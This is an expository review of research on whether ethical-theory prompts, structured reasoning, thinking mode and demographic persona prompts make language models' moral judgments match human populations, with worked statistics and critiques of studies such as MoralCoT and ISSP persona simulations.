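The human votes have problems too. The voters chose to play an online game and do not represent any particular population. Votes fall from 15.3 million on the first scenario to 6.9 million on the last, so the later results come only from people who kept playing. Some scenarios, as the paper prints them, offer no clear choice. One reads in full: "Oh no! A trolley is heading towards 5 sentient robots. What do you do?"

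The main text reports that models accepted the bribery scenario only under egoism (12%) and family loyalty (75%), but the appendix gives 41% for utilitarianism. The 75% figure also can't come from one answer per model unless some answers are missing, because 75% of 14 models is 10.5.

The paper also gives contradictory figures for how much of the public favours sacrificing oneself to save five people. The figure in the text is 82%, which makes the models' 29% under the law-abiding prompt look far off. In the table of votes it is only 38%, which is close to the law-abiding result and 62 points below the 100% under the utilitarian prompt.

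### Moral foundations scores and "morally programmed" models

A theory prompt can change more than a model's verdicts on dilemmas. In 2024, Huang and colleagues gave models short definitions of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, followed by the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores each foundation from 0 to 5.

GPT-4o's scores changed most under the utilitarian prompt. Mistral 7B's scores varied more than the other models' and were lowest under utilitarianism and highest under virtue ethics. Claude 3 Haiku's scores barely changed. The results cover only these three models because others refused to answer much of the questionnaire.

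Lower scores under utilitarianism make some sense, because a utilitarian values loyalty, authority and sanctity only for their effects on well-being. But Huang and colleagues didn't work out beforehand what scores a utilitarian should get or compare the models with people. Their experiment shows that a sentence or two in the prompt could shift some 2024 models' answers, but not that the models applied the theories correctly or came closer to human opinion.

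In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a deontological and a utilitarian chatbot from GPT-4o to see whether talking to one would change people's moral views. The experiment required the two chatbots to argue from different principles, so the researchers first ran a separate validation study. They report that the chatbots "reliably generated responses aligned with the intended moral principles", but the article gives no figures for this check and leaves the details to a supplement.

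The main experiments offer some indirect support. In the first, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, then again a week later while discussing each one with a chatbot. Those who talked to the deontological version became more deontological, with no significant change in how utilitarian they were, and the utilitarian version had the opposite effect. The two chatbots must therefore have argued differently, and in roughly the intended directions. The study did not test whether the chatbots' verdicts resembled those of any population.

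### Why one theory fits a mixed public badly

Even a model that applied a theory perfectly would usually predict public opinion badly. Suppose that 75% of a population would pull the lever in the switch case and 20% would push the man off the footbridge. A simulation that follows one theory predicts 0% or 100% for each case, with these errors in percentage points:

| Simulated respondent | Lever | Push | Error on lever | Error on push | Average error |
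|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | Yes | Yes | 25 | 80 | 52.5 |
| Strict deontologist | No | No | 75 | 20 | 47.5 |
| Deontologist who allows side effects | Yes | No | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |

The deontologist who allows side effects does best because this view happens to match the majority in both cases, but it leaves out everyone who disagrees. No single theory can reproduce both results exactly. A population of 20% utilitarians, 25% strict deontologists and 55% deontologists who allow side effects would reproduce them.

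Repeated sampling is unlikely to restore the missing disagreement, because models' answers tend to vary too little even without a theory prompt.

Many individuals are mixed as well. Lyu and colleagues measured people's views by process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski introduced in 2013. It uses pairs of dilemmas about the same kind of harm. In one version the harm brings a greater benefit, so the theories conflict, and in the other it doesn't, so both theories reject it. If C is the share of harms a person rejects when the theories agree, and I is the share when they conflict, then:

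Utilitarian inclination U = C − I

Deontological inclination D = I / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harms when the theories agree and 50% when they conflict has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. This person is sensitive to consequences and also strongly averse to causing harm. A consistent act utilitarian would accept every harm that is worth it and reject all others, which gives a U of 1 and leaves D undefined because its formula divides by zero. Such completely utilitarian respondents are rare, but Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five of them, one in the first experiment and four in the second.

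People also respond to considerations that a pure theory excludes. A strict utilitarian prompt, for example, tells the model to ignore the family ties in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas.

A theory prompt is better suited to finding out what a committed utilitarian or Kantian might say about a new case than to predicting what the public would say. Anyone who uses one to predict public judgments should try several wordings of the theory, sample each more than once, and check that the predictions are more accurate than those from the same model without a theory and those from a rule that always gives the same answer.

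## Prompts that ask for several ethical theories or for longer reasoning

A single ethical theory is a poor fit for a public with mixed moral views, so researchers have also tried prompts that use several theories or make the model reason for longer before it answers. Some of these prompts make a model agree more often with majority labels, but there is much less evidence that they help it predict how a population's judgments split.

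### One dilemma, five theories

In one case from moral psychology, a wealthy stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's mailbox blue without asking the neighbour. Would it be morally acceptable for Hank to do it?

One design puts all the theories into a single prompt, which could run like this:

- Which choice would produce the most well-being for everyone affected?
- Would painting the mailbox break a duty or violate anyone's rights?
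- What would a person of good character do?
- What does Hank owe his neighbour, given their relationship?
- Could anyone reasonably reject a principle that allowed this?
- Taking all of this into account, is it acceptable? Answer yes or no.

The model answers in order, so an early answer about the million dollars can affect later ones about duty. Researchers should therefore vary the order of the theories.

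Another design sends a separate request for each theory and combines the results afterwards. The theories can't influence each other this way, but the researcher has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose each request returns a verdict and a score from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable). These scores are invented for illustration:

| Theory | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
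| Utilitarianism | 95 | Yes |
| Contractualism | 60 | Yes |
| Care ethics | 45 | No |
| Virtue ethics | 40 | No |
| Deontology | 20 | No |

The majority vote is no, three to two. But the average score is 52, just above the midpoint, so averaging gives a yes. If the researcher weights deontology at 40%, virtue and care ethics at 20% each, and the other two at 10% each, the weighted average is 40.5 and the answer is no again.

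The researcher can also give the five answers back to the model and let it choose. The verdict then depends on which theory that model favours. The single prompt always leaves this choice to the model, because its last question doesn't specify how to weigh the theories.

Each of these rules produces a single yes or no, which hides the disagreement between the theories. To simulate a population, a researcher could instead treat the weights as the shares of people who follow each theory. If a fifth of the public followed each one, 40% would say yes. The average score of 52 can't replace this percentage, because it measures how acceptable the act is, not how many people accept it. The researcher would have to estimate the weights from human answers to other scenarios, since the theories don't specify how many people follow them.

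### Weights that depend on agreement

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* used a single prompt to score 42,501 quarrels from Reddit on five criteria: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. It then pooled the scores across models separately for each criterion, so it doesn't test whether combining theories brings a model closer to people. However, its method for weighting models could also be used to weight theories.

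The method starts with a guess about which acts are acceptable. It uses that guess to estimate how each model scores acceptable and unacceptable acts, then uses the estimates to improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing much. It gives more influence to models whose scores clearly separate the two groups.

Extreme scores can badly distort a simple average. The researchers added a fake model, which answered 0 or 1 at random, to four real models whose scores were mostly moderate. On all five criteria, the average then agreed with the fake model's scores more than with any real model's. The weighted method's results barely changed. A theory that produces extreme scores could skew an average in the same way, as utilitarianism's score of 95 did for Hank.

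However, the weights increase with agreement between models, so a mistake that most models share would gain influence. Theories can also overlap. The pooled scores for justice and virtue correlated at about .83, compared with .55 for deontology and utilitarianism, so a majority vote that includes both justice and virtue partly counts the same consideration twice.

The pooled judgments matched people's on 56% of all items for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. The comparison used 400 scenarios, so sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way, and the deontology figure is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The models' prompt was also less clear about the task than the instructions people received. It began "You represent a wide range of people's thoughts" and asked how likely the public was to see the behaviour as moral, so the match could be low because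 the models were guessing public opinion while people were applying a theory.

### Questions about when to break a rule

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, didn't name any theories in their prompt. They based it on research into how people decide whether someone may break a rule. According to that research, people consider what the rule is for, whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and what else is at stake. The prompt, called MoralCoT (for "moral chain of thought"), asks the model in turn:

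1. whether the action violates any rule
2. what the reason for the rule is
3. who is affected
4. who will be worse off, and by how much
5. who will be better off, and by how much
6. whether the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs
7. whether, taking all of this into account, the action was OK.

In Hank's case, the rule against interfering with other people's property protects the owner's interests. The neighbour loses little, and Hank gains a fortune that he could share, so the answers to the questions suggest that the act is acceptable. Jin and colleagues report that many people accept it, especially if Hank gives the neighbour much of the money.

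They tested the prompt on 148 vignettes, of which 66 were about jumping a queue, 54 about damaging property and 28 about "cannonballing" into a pool at a summer camp that forbids it. American crowdworkers had judged each one. For example, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone skip an airport queue when their flight leaves in three hours. The model was InstructGPT (text-davinci-002), and the results are averages over four wordings of each prompt:

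| Method | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 53.9 | 64.4% | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Random guessing | 49.4 | 48.8% | 0.35 | 1.00 |

F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" labels that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Weighted F1 also calculates this score for "no" and averages the two scores, weighting each by its number of cases. The last two columns measure how far the model's probability of "yes" is from people's answers, so lower is better.

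MoralCoT raised F1 by more than 10 points but accuracy by less than 2. With the plain prompt, the model nearly always answered "no". The published figures imply that it approved about 6 of the 58 acts labeled permissible with the plain prompt and about 24 with MoralCoT. With MoralCoT, it also approved about 17 of the 90 acts labeled impermissible. Always answering "no" would give an accuracy of 60.8%, and neither prompt did much better. Nearly all of the F1 gain came from the queue vignettes, where the score rose from 42 to 62. On the property vignettes, it stayed at about 70.

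MoralCoT did not predict the division of opinion any better. The mean absolute error stayed at 0.38, slightly worse than random guessing, and the cross-entropy doubled to 3.20. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence of people's answers relative to the model's, plus an amount that depends only on people's answers. A model that always gave "yes" and "no" equal chances would score ln 2, or 0.69, which is far better than MoralCoT's score.

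Overconfidence can raise cross-entropy sharply while barely changing absolute error. Suppose 30% of people approve of an act. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 1% has an absolute error of 0.29 and a cross-entropy of 1.39. If the probability falls to 0.01%, the absolute error rises only to 0.30, but the cross-entropy rises to 2.76. MoralCoT probably pushes the model's final answer towards certainty, because the model has already written whether the benefits outweigh the costs before it reaches the last question.

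Some of the error comes from the human data. For the pool vignettes, the researchers converted "definitely not OK" to 0.25 instead of 0, so a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0 would show some error even if everyone condemned the act. This affects only 28 of the 148 vignettes.

It is also doubtful that the model followed the reasoning the prompt was meant to produce. When Jin and colleagues tested the intermediate questions separately, InstructGPT did better than chance at identifying who gains and who loses, but only about as well as chance at judging whether an act fitted the purpose of the rule. People thought on average that Hank would want about $800 to have his own mailbox painted by a stranger, while InstructGPT's estimate was $1. The questions about who benefits may have helped mainly because they led the model to say "yes" more often, when it had nearly always said "no".

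### Whether naming theories helps

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested 12 newer open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, on the same 148 vignettes with four kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a verdict, and the second for reasoning and then a verdict. The third told the model to reason from care ethics and from Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. The fourth, called "first principles", named no ethical theory and told the model to work from basic premises to a conclusion.

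| Prompt | Average accuracy on the 148 vignettes | Gain over verdict only, four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 58.3% | – |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 61.6% | 3.6 points |
| Care ethics and Schwartz's values | 63.1% | 3.7 points |
| First principles | 67.2% | 7.3 points |

Across all four datasets, adding a theory and a list of values improved accuracy by only 0.1 points over asking the model to reason in its own way (the two middle rows). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning before the verdict. With the verdict-only prompt, the average model was less accurate on the 148 vignettes than a program that always answers "no".

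Even these small gains may be overstated. Chakraborty and colleagues tested two of the models on the same four datasets to choose care ethics with Schwartz's values from 32 combinations of theory and value system, and first principles from six reasoning strategies. Some of the lead these choices showed is therefore probably luck. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 wrote the labels and people then checked them, so a higher score there partly means closer agreement with GPT-4.

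Letting a model choose between theories may work better than assigning one. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 100 scenarios from existing benchmarks. They varied whether the model had to reason in four set steps and whether it had to stick to one theory:

| | Free to use any theory | One assigned theory |
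|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Giving the model set steps helped only when it could use any theory. This is evidence against tying a model to a single theory, but the comparison is a little unfair. The single-theory figures are averages over five theories, including contractarianism, and the best of the five could have done better than the average. Some of the benchmark's items also come from parts built around a particular theory, so a model that correctly applies utilitarianism to an item about duties may well disagree with the label.

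Huang and colleagues also cite *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, as showing that models can understand and follow deontology and utilitarianism when given theory-specific instructions. That supports asking about each theory separately to find out what it implies, but it doesn't show that the combined answer will resemble the public's.

### How often models switch theories

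Models seem to mix ethical theories when they can choose which to use. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of the answers.

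"Switching" may overstate these changes, because the leading theory at a given step averaged only 24 to 29 points, and an even split among the five theories would give each 20. A change in the leading theory can therefore reflect a difference of a few points between steps that each drew on all five. The models were also more consistent than chance, since a leading theory picked at random at each step would change 80% of the time. The instructions may also have caused some of the changes, since all three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the step that asked for multiple perspectives.

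Answers that kept the same leading ethical theory throughout were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those that changed it at every step. The gap was 6.7 points for GPT-5, but for Llama, answers that changed theory at every step were right slightly more often. Researchers who want accurate verdicts have little reason to discard answers just because the theory changes.

### Turning thinking mode on

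Thinking mode makes a model generate reasoning before it answers, so a researcher can get longer reasoning without writing steps into the prompt. Madur compared the same five models with thinking on and off, using the majority verdict from the three runs on each scenario.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Theory labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
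| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The reasoning setting differs greatly between models. Qwen generated 80 times as much reasoning as Claude, and Gemini's "off" setting was its lowest level of thinking. Models that reasoned more did not reliably change more verdicts. For example, Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but changed fewer.

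Part of the change is noise. The theory labels, like the verdicts, varied between repeated runs with the same setting. The labels varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Comparing two batches of runs with thinking off would show how many changes to expect by chance.

Madur collected no human answers, so the experiment measures stability, not fidelity. Its results still limit how much thinking could have changed fidelity. If thinking changes 9% of a model's verdicts, the share that match the human majority can rise or fall by at most 9 percentage points. For Claude and Gemini, the limit on these scenarios is 1 point. The limit might be higher for a set with more disputed cases.

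With thinking off, the models disagreed with each other on 21 of the scenarios. Turning thinking on raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models on these scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This is weak evidence that thinking makes models agree more. Madur notes that the result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The 21 scenarios were also selected because the models disagreed on them, so some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared in a second batch of runs even with thinking off. More agreement between models also doesn't imply more agreement with people.

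### Reasons before or after the verdict

Many prompts ask for a verdict and then an explanation. The explanation can't affect the verdict, because the model generates the verdict first. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested this order and the reverse on 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The dilemmas varied the age, gender, social status, fitness and number of people at risk.

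Models chose to save the larger group more often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. For dilemmas with unequal groups, the researchers scored the choices from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the larger group). The average was 0.64 when models gave the verdict first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. This effect is much larger than in Madur's experiment, where few verdicts changed. The difference may be because this study included older and smaller models and every dilemma forced a choice between lives.

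Models unexpectedly appealed to consequences less when they reasoned before giving a verdict, even though they saved more people. Another model sorted their stated reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes, and deontological ones. The consequentialist share was 23 percentage points larger than the deontological share when the reasons came after the verdict, but only 5 points larger when they came before it.

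This is partly because of how Samway and colleagues sorted the reasons. They classed the view that all lives have equal value as deontological, and models that used this reason more often also tended to save the larger group. A researcher therefore can't infer from deontological language that a model will refuse to trade one life for several. Comparing a model's verdicts with people's also doesn't show whether their reasons are similar.

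Samway and colleagues also compared six models trained to reason at length with their closest ordinary counterparts, which were told to reason before answering. The reasoning model scored higher in all six pairs. The gains were largest where the ordinary model scored low. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58, while a version of it trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored 0.87. Qwen 3 32B, which can run with thinking on or off, scored 0.95 with it off and 1.00 with it on.

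The main analysis doesn't compare these choices with people's. A score of 1.00 may match the view of someone who thinks the car should always save the larger group, but it doesn't represent people who would choose differently.

For a simulation, it may be better to let the model reason and then ask what share of a named population would say yes. To test whether the theories help, a researcher could compare three versions of that prompt: one without reasoning, one with free reasoning, and one with reasoning of similar length that goes through the theories. The researcher would need to score all three against the real shares, because MoralCoT's results show that a prompt can make a model better at picking the majority's answer while making its probabilities worse.

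## Prompts that describe the respondent's demographics, country or language

To simulate how a particular population would answer, a researcher can list one person's traits in the prompt, name a country, or ask the question in that country's language. Such prompts sometimes bring a model's answers closer to the group's, but they also lead models to exaggerate differences between groups, and the benefit varies widely by country.

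This section covers prompts that describe the person making the judgment. Bias tests vary details about the people in the dilemma, such as whether the man on the side track is 30 or 80, to see whose lives a model favours. Some prompts, such as "You are an 80-year-old woman standing at the lever", describe the judge and also put her in the dilemma, so either could explain a changed verdict.

### Three levels at which a persona can be right

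To simulate real participants in the ISSP family survey, Dillion and colleagues gave a model seven facts about each one. A prompt in the same style could read:

> Answer this survey question as the person described here would. Use only these details.
>
> Sex: female. Age: 58. Country: Poland. Education: secondary school. Work: formerly in paid work. Religion: Catholic. Home: small town.
>
> Is it wrong for an adult to refuse to care for a sick parent? Answer from 1 (never wrong) to 5 (always wrong).

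A model's answer can be right about the particular person described in the prompt, about the average for similar people, or about how that average differs from another group's. Being right about one doesn't guarantee being right about the others.

Suppose that, on the scale from −4 to +4, older people rate an act −2.0 on average and younger people rate it −1.6. A model that gives −3.0 for the older group and −2.6 for the younger one is one point off on both averages but gets the difference between the groups exactly right. A model that gives −2.2 and −1.4 is only 0.2 points off on each average but doubles the difference. The second model is better for estimating how harshly older people judge the act, and the first is better for studying the generation gap.

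Neither model would predict individuals' ratings well. If ratings within each age group have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the groups are equally large, age explains less than 2% of the variation between people. Even a model with perfect group averages would then predict one person's rating barely better than a model that ignored age.

Differences between groups are also the hardest of the three to check. With 200 people in each age group, the survey itself measures the 0.4-point gap only to within about 0.3 points. Many published datasets have far fewer people per group.

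### 16,000 personas and their real answers

Dillion and colleagues drew 500 participants from each of the 32 countries in the 2022 ISSP survey, 16,000 people in all, and had Llama 3.3 70B answer 36 questions as each of them. They could then compare about 547,000 simulated answers with those people's actual answers.

The simulated and real answers correlated at .28. The mean squared error was 1.84, so simulated answers were typically off by more than one answer option. Llama's answers were also lower on average than the real ones (2.64 against 2.86).

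A correlation of .28 sounds like a modest ability to tell people apart, but it pools all 36 questions. Some questions get higher answers than others from nearly everyone, and a model can earn a positive correlation just by knowing which. The published correlations, slopes and errors imply that people's answers had a total variance of about 1.6. About 0.4 of this came from differences between the averages for each country and question. From these figures one can work out roughly how simpler predictions would have scored:

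| Prediction for each person's answer | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer with the persona prompt | .28 | 1.84 |
| The overall human average, 2.86, for every question | none | 1.6 |
| Llama's own estimate of the country's average | .26 | 1.5 |
| The true worldwide average for the question | .39 | 1.3 |
| The true country average for the question | .51 | 1.1 |

Llama's answers correlated about as strongly with the survey data when the prompt gave only the respondent's country as when it gave seven facts about the respondent, and the country-only prompts produced a smaller error. The error with the seven-fact personas was larger than the error from answering 2.86 every time.

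Squared error penalizes personas a little unfairly, because they had to answer in whole numbers and because a simulation that reproduces the spread of opinion must give some people answers that differ from the average. These reasons don't fully explain the weak correlation. The prompt may also have limited the model with its instructions to infer conservatively and "Do not add outside knowledge". A model that took these literally would have ignored much of what it knew about Poland or about Catholics.

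Personas did better for whole populations. In the earlier comparison of methods, their combined answers were more accurate than repeated sampling but less accurate than the best direct estimates of the spread of answers. Measured by earth mover's distance, personas were Llama's best method only in Iceland and Germany. A stronger model might produce better results with personas.

Accuracy varied a lot by country. In this table, the persona columns compare Llama's answers with individuals, and the last two columns compare each model's direct estimates with the country's averages:

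| Country | Personas, average correlation within a person | Personas, squared error | Llama's averages, squared error | GPT-4.1's averages, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | .43 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Germany | .37 | 1.47 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| United States | .28 | 1.70 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Japan | .20 | 2.07 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| South Africa | .19 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Slovenia | .16 | 2.27 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
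| India | .27 | 2.58 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

India has the largest persona error of all 32 countries, yet Llama estimated India's averages better than any other country's. Persona error is measured on individuals, so it includes the disagreement among people within a country. A country whose people disagree more, or use the ends of the scale more, will therefore look harder to simulate even if the model estimates its averages well.

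GPT-4.1's direct estimates were closer to the averages in South Africa and India than in the Netherlands (0.54), Denmark (0.59) or France (0.63), so they don't show a simple divide between Western and non-Western countries either.

Higher confidence in a persona's answer was only weakly associated with smaller errors (r = −.14), so Llama's confidence was little help in identifying bad predictions.

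### Why a trait may predict little even in people

Much of the weakness of personas comes from variation among people who share the same traits, rather than from language models. The ISSP figures imply that answers to the same question have a standard deviation of about 1.07 within a country, while the countries' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.42. Knowing every country's true average would therefore explain only about 13% of the variation in answers to a typical question. Yet country is a fairly informative trait, since it comes with a language, a history and a legal system.

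Other traits can be less informative. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested demographic prompts on data in which women and men gave comments almost the same average offensiveness rating. The paper also cites earlier work in which a person's own past ratings, or stated values, predicted that person's judgments better than demographic labels did. A researcher who wants to simulate individuals will therefore probably gain more by including a few of each person's real answers in the prompt than by adding another demographic label.

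If age makes no difference to how people judge a case, a good simulation should give the same answer whatever age the prompt states. An unchanged answer is therefore not necessarily a failure of the persona prompt, since a change could introduce a difference that real people don't show.

### When more traits lower agreement

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether models imitate people better when given a fuller description of them, using every combination of the traits recorded in five datasets. The study used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and a small DeepSeek R1. The prompts asked how a person with the given traits would rate a text.

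The models rated how toxic, offensive or polite a text was, judged its sentiment, or named the emotion in it. None of these tasks required a moral judgment. Rating toxicity or offensiveness comes closest, because people who call a comment toxic usually also disapprove of it.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On toxicity, four of the five models improved with a short description of the person, and no model did best with all eight traits. Mistral gained the most, from 0.276 without traits to 0.323 when given LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Gemma did best when given only the importance of religion to the person, while DeepSeek did best with no traits.

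The other tasks gave less encouragement:

- On politeness, four of the five models did best without any description. When the prompt included race, kappa fell by 0.10 for Llama (to 0.252) and by 0.14 for DeepSeek (to 0.101).
- On offensiveness, race was the only trait that helped, and only for Qwen and Mistral.
- On sentiment, three models gained a little and two gained nothing.
- On emotions, age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and Qwen's by 3.8, but every description made Gemma and DeepSeek worse.

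Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three traits, but their method exaggerates the peak. Eight traits can form 28 pairs and 56 trios, but only one full set. The best of 56 prompts will beat a single prompt partly by luck, even if the number of traits makes no difference. To avoid this, a researcher would have to choose the best trio on half of the texts and test it on the other half.

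Chance doesn't fully explain these results, since adding one trait cut DeepSeek's kappa on politeness by more than half. The models were also small, and a current large model may handle eight traits better. The safer conclusion is that a trait belongs in the prompt only if it improves the match with held-out human answers.

The traits that best explained differences between human raters were not reliably the ones that helped the models, so there seems to be no easy way to choose traits. However, each dataset had only five to nine traits to compare, so the test could have detected only a very strong relation.

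### Whom the prompts help and whom they hurt

A prompt can improve the match for one group and worsen it for another, and an average over everyone can hide this. Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this effect with 23 open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on five-point scales. The human data came from 971 people who rated 7,210 texts. Again, none of these ratings is a moral judgment, though offensiveness comes closest.

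For each text, the study compared the model's probabilities for the five answers with the ratings from one group, such as Black annotators or women. The score is 1 minus a quarter of the earth mover's distance between the two, so 1 is a perfect match.

When the prompt did not describe the rater, the models matched White and college-educated people best, so leaving out demographics does not make a prompt neutral. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that models were closest to White annotators on politeness and offensiveness, and that demographic cues rarely improved the match.

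Adding a description of the respondent helped 10 of the 11 models without post-training. Of the 12 post-trained models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effects for the post-trained models were near zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. On offensiveness, telling a post-trained model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving its answers about 0.3 steps further from theirs on the five-point scale. The loss was 0.035 each for women and Asian people, and 0.087 for Black women. Larger models matched people better overall but did not benefit more from the descriptions.

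The size of the shifts helps explain why. The next table shows how far each group's average rating actually differed from the overall average, and how far describing the group moved the post-trained models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, where adjacent answers are 0.25 apart.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
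| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Intimacy, Black | +0.048 | +0.030 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators on offensiveness but understated it on intimacy. They also produced a difference for women where there was almost none, and got the direction wrong for Asian annotators on politeness.

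A demographic prompt can also bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs from others. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), and most descriptions raised the ratings, which brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of the 11 descriptions moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A simple control is to score each persona against the wrong group as well. If the "Asian" prompt improves the match with White annotators just as much, the improvement comes from correcting a general error and provides no information about Asian annotators.

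Each text in this comparison had only about six human ratings, so a single group often had only a few raters per text. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their results with measures that are less sensitive to this and found the same main pattern. The small differences in the table are still less reliable than the large ones.

### Stereotyping and flattening

A persona prompt can lead a model to stereotype groups and flatten them at the same time. Stereotyping here means that the simulated answers of two groups differ more than the groups' real answers do, or differ in the wrong direction. Flattening means that the simulated answers within one group are too alike.

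In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that swore about religious politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Both groups gave it the same average rating. The men chose the two answers near the middle, while two of the women called it not offensive at all and one called it very offensive. Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% when told to answer as a woman and 12% when told to answer as a man. The model thus produced a large gap between the sexes that was absent from the average ratings, and it gave almost no probability to the "very offensive" answer that one woman chose. Eight raters are far too few to determine what men and women in general think of the comment, but the example shows how the two errors combine.

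Flattening also appears in the ISSP test. The published figures imply that, across all the questions and countries, the standard deviation of Llama's persona answers was about three quarters that of people's answers, even though the personas differed in age, religion and home country.

Models could have learned stereotypes from people. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012) found that Americans exaggerate the real moral differences between liberals, who put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives, who put more on loyalty, authority and purity. Text about politics contains many exaggerated descriptions of each side, often written by the other.

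In an early study of personas, *Moral Mimicry* (2023), Gabriel Simmons told models from the GPT-3 and OPT families that they were liberal or conservative, and found that this short cue changed their moral explanations to suit the label. But a caricature of a conservative would also use more words about loyalty and authority, so researchers have to compare the size of the change with the real difference between liberals and conservatives to judge whether the imitation is accurate.

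Political identity may still be a better trait to include than sex or age, because it summarizes a person's opinions and not just their circumstances. It also makes the task easier and less interesting, because telling a model that someone is conservative comes close to telling it their view on abortion.

### Estimating the moral values of 48 countries

To compare countries, researchers usually ask models about the average person in each country rather than a specific individual. The largest study of this kind on morality, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), compared models' estimates with answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries.

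*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people rated statements about six moral concerns from 1 to 5: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ten times per question, to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro.

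Overall, the models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia endorse these concerns, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Errors across the six concerns were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models underestimated purity and equality in most countries, and did so more in less Westernized ones. A second questionnaire, based on a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, gave a similar pattern with data from 63 countries.

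The second questionnaire makes it unlikely that one odd set of items explains the result, but the human scores also have weaknesses. Participants answered online, so those in poorer countries were probably more educated and more connected than their neighbours. People in some countries also tend to agree more readily with whatever a questionnaire states, so part of the "moral concern" that the models missed may be this tendency to agree. The models would still have failed to predict the scores, but that is a less serious failure than misrepresenting what Nigerians or Moroccans care about.

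Accuracy follows a less uniform pattern on the ISSP survey, which used random samples. Estimates were good for India and South Africa but poor for France and Japan. The ISSP questions were about family roles, while the other study's were about broad moral concerns, and the two studies tested different models. A researcher can't infer from either study that a model will be accurate for a given country on a new topic.

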